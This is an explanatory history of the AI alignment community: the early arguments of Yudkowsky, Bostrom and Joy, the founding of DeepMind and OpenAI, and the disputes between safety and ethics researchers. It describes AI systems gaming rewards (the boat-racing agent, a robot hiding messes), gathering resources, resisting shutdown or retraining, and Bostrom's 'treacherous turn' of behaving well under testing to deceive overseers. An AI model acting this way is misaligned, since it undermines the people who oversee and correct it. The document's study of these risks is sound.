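# Why people worried about AI risk chose alignment work over opposing AI, and how the alignment community is organised

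## The choice facing people who fear advanced AI

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it grew out of the fear that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. People in the field call this danger existential risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

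People who fear advanced AI can try to make it safe, try to slow or stop its development, or ignore the matter and hope for the best. For about two decades, most of the organised effort went into making it safe, and very little into stopping it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace described two options for people who fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world and destroys humanity. They could build a harmless machine that takes over the world first, or they could try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second option was obvious enough to deserve consideration, and she found its neglect odd. Her impression was that worried people had historically "dismissed and ignored" it, although a weaker rule, not to speed AI up, was popular.

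Grace was arguing for the neglected option, so one might discount her impression a little, but the funding is consistent with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade rich technology donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into grants and nonprofits meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The people who came up this way found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The donors funded more than technical research, but what they funded was very different from public protest. The campaign group ControlAI now pays YouTube creators to warn the general public, which is a change of strategy.

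### Why advanced AI might be dangerous

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a network that contains a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. They give the network examples to imitate or tasks to attempt, score the results, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers so that the scores improve. The finished system may write essays or working programs, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they do, and no line of code specifies the system's goals. When it misbehaves, engineers therefore can't look for a faulty line, as programmers can with ordinary software written line by line.

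An AI system can end up with the wrong goal because its developers reward the wrong thing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is fine. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that learned to run to the end of a game level, where a coin had always been, and kept running there after the researchers moved the coin. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite both cases in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) as the concrete grounds for a larger worry.

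The larger worry is that as AI systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions towards more distant goals, with no human watching each step, and will end up working against people if those goals are wrong. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, so a system that plans well will tend to gather these whatever its original purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this idea as "instrumental convergence". Being switched off would also get in the way of most goals. Developers can correct a mistaken goal in a weak system by retraining it, but a very capable system might be able to prevent this.

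The boat and coin experiments were real but harmless. Concluding from them that AI could cause human extinction requires a further argument about far more capable machines, and people who accept what the experiments show often reject that argument. The problem of correcting AI systems now concerns scientists as well as philosophers. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review, noted that scientists regard autonomous systems as especially risky because people find it hard to step in and limit the damage.

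### What alignment researchers do

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. A report on The Public's Radio described the problem as how AI companies would keep something smarter than us on our side if they built it.

One task for alignment researchers is to find ways to train models on work that people cannot reliably judge. Developers already train language models partly by having people compare a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but it fails when the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, if a model writes ten thousand lines of code and reports that the code has no security holes, the person rating that report cannot check it.

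In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this called debate. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the model gives an answer, a second system (in practice often a copy of the model) attacks it, and the two argue back and forth. In the case of the code, the attacker might pick out one function and explain how an intruder could exploit it, and the defender would have to show why that fails. The supervisor decides which system won the argument about that function, without reading the ten thousand lines, and training uses her verdict. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one. If a model can defend both equally well, the method trains it to be persuasive.

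Researchers then have to find out whether debate works, which is difficult because they want to use it where nobody can check the answers. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that they practise on tasks where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues took up the idea the following year. For example, a layperson might supervise a model on medical questions, and a doctor would mark the result. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether debate works on questions that no expert can check.

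Other alignment researchers study a model's internal computations, hoping to learn how it produces its outputs and to predict what it will do. Safety research is much broader than alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers tests of finished systems, estimates of the risk of losing control of them, the security of the places where they are tested, and the work of specifying, building and verifying them.

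### The neighbouring fields and movements

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. Much of it happens at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Capabilities research and alignment research overlap. For example, alignment researchers helped develop training on human preferences, which made language models into products people wanted to use.

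AI governance deals with the laws, standards and company rules that determine who may build or use which systems. One example is a proposal to require a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s around the discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions caused by systems already in use. A typical subject is face recognition that makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others.

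Many of the people in alignment came from two overlapping movements. The rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong, who aim to reason better and began worrying about AI early. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, it first focused on extreme poverty and moved towards AI as its leading thinkers gave more weight to the interests of future people. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with effective altruism.) Longtermism is the belief that the welfare of people in the far future should be a priority now. On this view, extinction is uniquely bad because nobody would come afterwards. People can also fear AI without being longtermists, since extinction would kill everyone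 alive today.

The alignment community consists of the researchers and funders who work on alignment because they fear catastrophe from advanced AI, along with their organisations and forums. It is much smaller than the AI safety field, though outsiders often treat the two as the same.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

The confusion comes partly from the phrase "AI safety", which used to suggest practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently.

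The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very broad definition of AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, work on biased hiring software counts as much as work on rogue superintelligence. They think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked. In practice, though, researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as topics for other fields. The main stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post their work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

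They first object that the narrower definition, in terms of future catastrophe, splits research topics in two. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and little of it is specific to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that the text it learned from contained such things. They also think the narrow definition does practical damage, because a community that ranks every project by the harm it would prevent should prevent more harm than one that marks some projects down in advance. Under such a ranking, they argue, work on extinction would keep its place if it deserved to, though they suspect it would not.

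Even if they rank projects on their merits, people who think extinction is likely will always put preventing it first. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, reasoned this way in 2023. When an interviewer raised dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once we are all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026) quote the remark in *Whose Safety?* as an example of a calculus in which harm to Black people never counts as a catastrophe.

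Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the general form of this complaint the distraction argument, which holds that talent, money and attention go to improbable disasters while harms that are happening now, mostly to marginalised groups, have to wait. They also record a complaint from the other direction, that a demand for "justice" may give an engineer nothing definite to build. In their study of 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics camp. Individual researchers are harder to sort, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

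Silva and Oduro counted the papers differently and found that safety grew from 0.5% of the work at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap comes from how the papers were sorted. A language model put each paper into a single category, using a definition of ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a paper on discrimination would tend to be counted as ethics whatever its author called it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI* that safety researchers have meanwhile widened their subject in response to criticism.

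### Four positions on advanced AI

The press often presents the argument about AI as a fight between two sides, divided by how much they fear it. This hides the choice between making AI safe and stopping it. The magazine Prospect described the 2023 struggle over the leadership of OpenAI as one between "doomers" and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and see most calls for restraint as harmful. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions by the news agency AFP, adds a cautious middle made up of large technology companies. Its doomers include Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic; Tegmark, who organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. All three take the danger seriously, but Amodei's company trains frontier models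 and Yudkowsky wants nobody to train them.

The guide also has no camp for the many people who oppose AI on other grounds, although it mentions the resistance to data centres across the United States. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, Jasmine Sun spoke of "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. Justen describes both a left-leaning coalition angry about copyright, energy and water use and a part of Donald Trump's base that worries about jobs, children and religious values.

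| Position | Is extinction a serious risk? | Is powerful AI desirable in the end? | What should people do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Usually no; the warnings are doomsday fantasy | Yes, and delay costs lives | Build faster and keep regulation light |
| Alignment researcher | Yes | Usually yes, if it is safe | Work out how to make it safe, often inside an AI company |
| Pause advocate | Yes | Opinions differ; for many, yes, once someone can show it is safe | Halt or slow frontier development |
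| Broad anti-AI campaigner | Opinions differ; seldom the main complaint | Mostly no, at least in its present form | Block data centres, protect jobs, artists and children, restrain the companies |

The answers about desirability explain much of this choice. An alignment researcher and an accelerationist may want much the same future but disagree about whether it is safe to pursue it quickly. Justen observes that the typical safety advocate likes technology and enjoys riding in a driverless car, and that left-leaning opponents of AI tend to despise AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do. Someone who both hopes for and fears superintelligence would give up something they want by stopping it, unlike a campaigner who never wanted it.

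People who fear advanced AI do not always stick to one response. An alignment researcher may favour a pause because it would give the research time to catch up. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the same year that ITPro Today relayed reports that he would launch his own AI lab. Some have changed their minds completely. By Justen's account, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible in 1998, was trying to design a benevolent one by 2001, and now calls for everyone to stop.

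## 2000–2011: From hastening superintelligence to making it safe

The first organisation to take up AI risk began as an attempt to speed up AI. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a long plan in a mailing-list message headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The plan was to use open-source software to start a new AI industry. Its goal was the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people start to improve themselves and change becomes too fast to foresee. His target date was 2010, assuming work started soon.

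His readers were mostly transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind. In February 2000, a mailing list called SL4 opened for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risk. On 27 July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations, describes the institute's original purpose as "to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence".

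The institute's purpose soon changed. When it obtained tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky sent out an announcement, preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He wrote that the institute was working on "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, and on "Friendly AI", which he explained as "goal architectures for benevolence". It was also "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI" to others in the field.

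Yudkowsky later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. If so, nobody needed to choose its goals, and building it sooner could only help. He came to think that a mind can be extremely good at reaching a goal without caring whether that goal is good. He still wanted superintelligence, but now thought someone had to design its goals first.

Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the same case to academics. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that the designers of a superintelligence would choose its original motivations and might be unable to stop it afterwards, so they had to make those motivations friendly to humans. A year earlier, he had described how this could go wrong, using the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system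 into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

LittleSis dates the institute's focus on risk to 2005, several years after the first work on Friendly AI. The two dates are compatible, since someone can study friendliness as part of a plan to build the machine. By 2011 the Singularity Institute described its purpose as to "ensure that the powerful effects of advanced machine intelligence are beneficial for society". It still hoped for those effects, and wrote that machines with stable, beneficial goals could bring "unprecedented well-being". In none of these statements did it ask anyone to stop. (It now does, under the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

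### Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

The founders could have chosen to oppose AI instead. Three months before they set up the institute, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had proposed stopping its development in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired (Joy, 2000). Joy wrote that a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He thought they might arrive by 2030.

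Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but these technologies might require only knowledge, so small groups or individuals could use them. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, their products might copy themselves and keep multiplying after a single accident.

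Joy first considered other ways to avoid the dangers. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. Shields could be as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but Joy pointed out that it might attack the biosphere itself. He therefore proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

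Joy cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty banning them. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for the new technologies. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in national laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

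The essay was widely read, and that summer Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that it was getting "a lot of buzz". Kurzweil's reply was the most interesting, because he agreed with Joy about the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued by many separate projects, so there was no single programme to close. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He also thought a ban would give up too much, and asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same techniques.

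Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree never to build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment, or could make their devices fetch the instructions for copying from a secure central server. These rules are sensible, but they all concern physical replicators, and Kurzweil offered no equivalent for an intelligent machine. To reassure readers, he cited computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. But people learned to deal with viruses by surviving them, which would be impossible with a disaster that caused extinction.

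People still argue that a ban cannot work and that it would throw away great benefits. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

### Bostrom's case for changing the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom turned the first reply into a strategy. The paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more. In his rough ranking of the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in.

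Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and commercially valuable, someone will probably develop it, and a ban will not stop everyone. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a few violations do only a little damage, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could wipe out humanity. People can, however, influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for example by developing vaccines before anyone perfects a new biological weapon.

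He then applied the rule to superintelligence and concluded that "getting superintelligence early is desirable". He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point. He also argued that if superintelligence came first, it could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

This last step is weaker than the rest. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it may be less dangerous in thirty years than in ten if people use the time to learn how to give it good goals. Slowing down nanotechnology could also ensure that superintelligence comes first. The rule can be applied within AI too, where it favours research on goals over research on raw capability, which is close to what alignment researchers came to do.

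Bostrom also thought that restraint could sometimes work. In the same paper, he wrote that if dangerous nanobots were much easier to build than defences against them, he would want strict temporary limits on the technology, with inspections, and would accept the use of force against countries that refused. He said his doubts about bans applied especially to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Frontier AI companies now train their models in large data centres with specialised chips, so it isn't obvious that those doubts apply to frontier AI.

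Bostrom did rule out giving up technology for good, through his definition of existential risk. He defined it as a risk whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a humanity that lives on comfortably but never develops much further has suffered an existential disaster. Someone like Joy, who doubted that near-immortality through robotics was worth pursuing, has no reason to accept this. The disagreement is about what the future is for, so forecasts about AI won't settle it.

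### How much delay is safety worth?

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked how a person who wants the technology should trade speed against safety. He began with the case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. At those rates, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person, he offered a second estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which still comes to more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

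Bostrom argued that a person who wants to do the most good should focus on preventing extinction rather than speeding up technology, because extinction loses the whole future, while delay loses only the part that passes in the meantime. He held this even though, by his reasoning, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

Suppose the stars will be usable for *T* years and humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to use them, so the expected value of the future is proportional to *p* × *T*. Waiting *D* years loses about *p* × *D*, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T*. A wait that achieves this gain is worthwhile if *D* is less than 0.01 × *T* / *p*. Galaxies last for billions of years and *p* is at most 1, so *D* can be at least 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. This matches Bostrom's figure that one percentage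 point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a delay of one year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one part in a billion.

The argument does not support abandoning the technology, because all the value in it comes from eventually settling the stars. Setting *D* equal to *T* leaves nothing, just as extinction does. But it supports very long pauses, provided that they reduce the risk even slightly. On its own, it favours slowing AI down far more than the alignment community did for the next two decades. The obstacle was the belief that nobody could enforce a pause, or that a pause would not improve safety, and "Astronomical Waste" contains no evidence about either. Later writers mostly dropped the part about haste. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, they generally use the phrase for the value lost through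 extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the value lost through delay.

The conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. Bostrom thought many views besides utilitarianism would support it, so long as they add up welfare across people and don't heavily discount the future. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people will reject the calculation.

### If only people now alive count

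Bostrom also considered that view. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He thought this would be a huge disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

The answer changes if there is even a small chance, say 1%, that advanced technology will let some people now alive live for an extremely long time. They could lose an enormous amount through extinction, or through delay if they die of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who cares only about people now alive should weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of delay, and put more emphasis on speed.

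For years afterwards Bostrom gave priority to reducing existential risk, in the later paper *Existential Risk* and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He then went back to the people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy if

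(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so most people don't want simply to maximise life expectancy. His later models account for this and for the option of waiting while safety improves. In the simplest version with waiting, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. The launch would then have a 19% chance of killing everyone.

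In more detailed versions he assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before general use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, including Kurzweil's worry that the work would move underground.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops the case in which Bostrom had already said that speed matters more, so it doesn't retract "Astronomical Waste". It does not analyse the other case. In the preface on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that the analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk had been put off and "might never get done". Replying to a critic in the comments there, he said that he would not call the view he had modelled the correct one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*,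 read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Recruitment by essay and conference

In the 2000s these arguments reached newcomers mainly through blogs. Yudkowsky helped to start Overcoming Bias in 2006 and then LessWrong, and wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly. The sites became centres for discussing rationality, AI safety and existential risk together, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so people who came to learn about probability could also become worried about superintelligence.

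Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes the essays as having the arrogance of a man who never attended college, and treats this as part of their charm. It adds that one essay helped the journalist understand Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, or at least gave "the illusion" of understanding it.

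The institute also held a conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012. It brought well-known thinkers together with members of the public interested in AI and the future. By 2011 the institute was advertising its standing among technologists. It quoted Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the movement, on the "tremendous currency" of its ideas in Silicon Valley.

People who enjoy long essays about reasoning, or a weekend of talks about the Singularity, are likely to be fond of technology and good at abstract problems, so they would find designing a friendly superintelligence more inviting than campaigning to ban one. Their inclination probably reinforced the founders' preference, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the arguments. Newcomers can now also enter the field through courses and fellowships.

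### Do these roots discredit the field?

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that this history should count against AI safety. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to humanity's expansion into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Silva and Oduro's summary of the argument, these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and keep its ideas about IQ. Their believers think the same AI could bring about either a utopia or an apocalypse. Fear of the apocalypse has not stopped them from building it, and has led some to try to build it first.

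Much of the history is right. Yudkowsky announced his plans to transhumanists, and the founders named their institute after the Singularity. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures (intellectually accomplished people having too few children) as one way humanity might lose its potential. He added, however, that IQ scores were rising and that natural selection was too slow to matter. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, recalls a "very racist email" that Bostrom sent in the 1990s and apologised for after it came to light in 2023.

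None of this settles whether a machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous, because an argument can be sound even if the person who made it held repugnant views. People outside the bundle also share the fear. Joy, who thought a robotic existence would not be a human one, was as alarmed as anyone. The label also covers people who disagree about what to do. A longtermist who follows "Astronomical Waste" should accept a delay of a million years for a small gain in safety, while a transhumanist who hopes to live to see the Singularity can't wait even fifty. Roytburg and Miller also trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they see its concern with control and the ethicists' concern with justice as complementary, and argue that a truly safe system would have to be just.

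The criticism is more convincing as an account of motives. Whether or not the link to eugenics holds, the people who first weighed the dangers of superintelligence badly wanted to have it. So even before they had looked at whether a ban could work, they had a reason to prefer making it safe over giving it up.

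## 2010–2021: Worried people found AI companies

Between 2010 and 2021, people who feared advanced AI helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that now lead its development. They expected someone to build very powerful AI whatever they did, so they wanted a careful group to build it first. Some donors to early alignment research also funded the companies.

### DeepMind

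Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had been thinking about the dangers of AI for years. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he read a book by Ray Kurzweil while working as a software engineer, decided there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and went back to university to study the subject.

Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how to build AI safely. In 2009 he wrote that it seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design. He thought this would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that would back several promising teams, develop ideas about safety in the background, and concentrate on safety once a team started to make serious progress. This plan's weakness is that it relies on someone recognising that moment and still being able to slow down.

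TIME describes DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and then using it to solve humanity's problems. The founders dealt with safety separately from this mission. According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, Legg led a technical safety team whose work included a "big red button" for switching off misbehaving machines. Google bought the company in January 2014 for more than $400 million. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind made the sale conditional on Google setting up an AI ethics board.

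DeepMind found its first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute. Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel helped to pay for, according to LittleSis. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and used his knowledge of chess to get Thiel's attention. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, puts Thiel's investment at about $2.25 million. LittleSis also lists Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among DeepMind's owners before the sale.

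In the 2023 profile, Legg gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028, the year by which he thinks there is an even chance that human-level AI will have arrived. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a polling organisation, told TIME that the risks justify halting development. Legg accepts that the risks are enormous, but has "a feeling this is doable".

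### Winning over mainstream researchers

Most AI researchers did not share Legg's worries. He recalled that a lot of people found talk of AGI "completely bonkers". Until 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, thought his forecast was crazy. The alignment community needed AI researchers, since they were building the systems and had the skills to make them safer.

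Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument academic standing. One of its most important ideas is the "treacherous turn". A weak AI system with bad goals has a reason to behave well during testing, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to resist them. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Musk and Sam Altman both read the book before they founded OpenAI.

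Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the worry in terms his colleagues already used. He wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. A system making such decisions chooses actions that score well on a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. If the function leaves out something people value, better decisions may do more damage. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch a centre under Russell at Berkeley, its largest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

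In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. It kept the press out. The meeting led to an open letter calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The accompanying list of research topics ranged from legal liability for self-driving cars to keeping control of very capable systems. Musk, Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's founders and thousands of others signed the letter. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

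The letter did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. A researcher who thought superintelligence was a century away could sign it without embarrassment, which helps explain the long list of names. For the same reason, the signatures are poor evidence that AI researchers feared extinction.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned the worry into ordinary machine-learning problems. Its running example is a cleaning robot:

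- The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (harmful side effects).
- It may cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It may need to learn what its owner wants while asking only a few questions (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
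- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Researchers could work on these problems straight away. To prevent side effects, for example, they might penalise the robot for every change it makes to the room. If the penalty also covers changes other people make, the robot may try to stop them from moving things. An engineer can build a small simulation, see this happen and try a better penalty without having any opinion about superintelligence.

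This brought in people whom Bostrom's book would have put off, but it left out part of the problem he described. A robot that breaks a vase isn't hiding its intentions, so a fix that works on it might fail on a system that understands its designers and has reason to deceive them.

### Why they kept the tone friendly

People worried about AI risk chose to cooperate with AI researchers mostly because they needed them. They wanted to hire researchers, fund them and change what they worked on, which is hard to do while calling their work a threat to humanity. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, wanted the new organisation to enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", and thought its announcement mainly had to appeal to researchers. Even mild warnings drew scorn, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical".

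There was also little to gain from opposing AI at the time. AI systems were not yet doing anything that would have drawn large protests, and few politicians had heard of alignment. People worried about AI risk relied instead on rich donors and their access to the people who ran AI laboratories. Many of them also wanted superintelligence eventually and did not want to fight the people who might build it.

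People who had taken a friendly approach and presented safety as a normal part of good engineering found it awkward to add that some of that engineering should not happen at all.

### OpenAI

By 2015 Musk was frightened of the company he had invested in. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI originated from Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" for siding with humans (Fortune, 2026). In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He gave no further argument for either claim in the email, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

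A month later Altman proposed that safety be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. He and Musk were also planning a letter about regulation, which he suggested holding back until the laboratory was under way. In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

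The public announcement of 11 December 2015 was vaguer. The founders promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from the need to make money, and acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used incorrectly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quotes them as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely". Open Philanthropy quoted the shorter wording in March 2017, so OpenAI had probably dropped "safely" by then.

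Brockman explained that wide distribution was meant as a safety measure, because many people with AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed. He accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress comes in a sudden leap, open publication helps unscrupulous developers with the most hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was right for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits.

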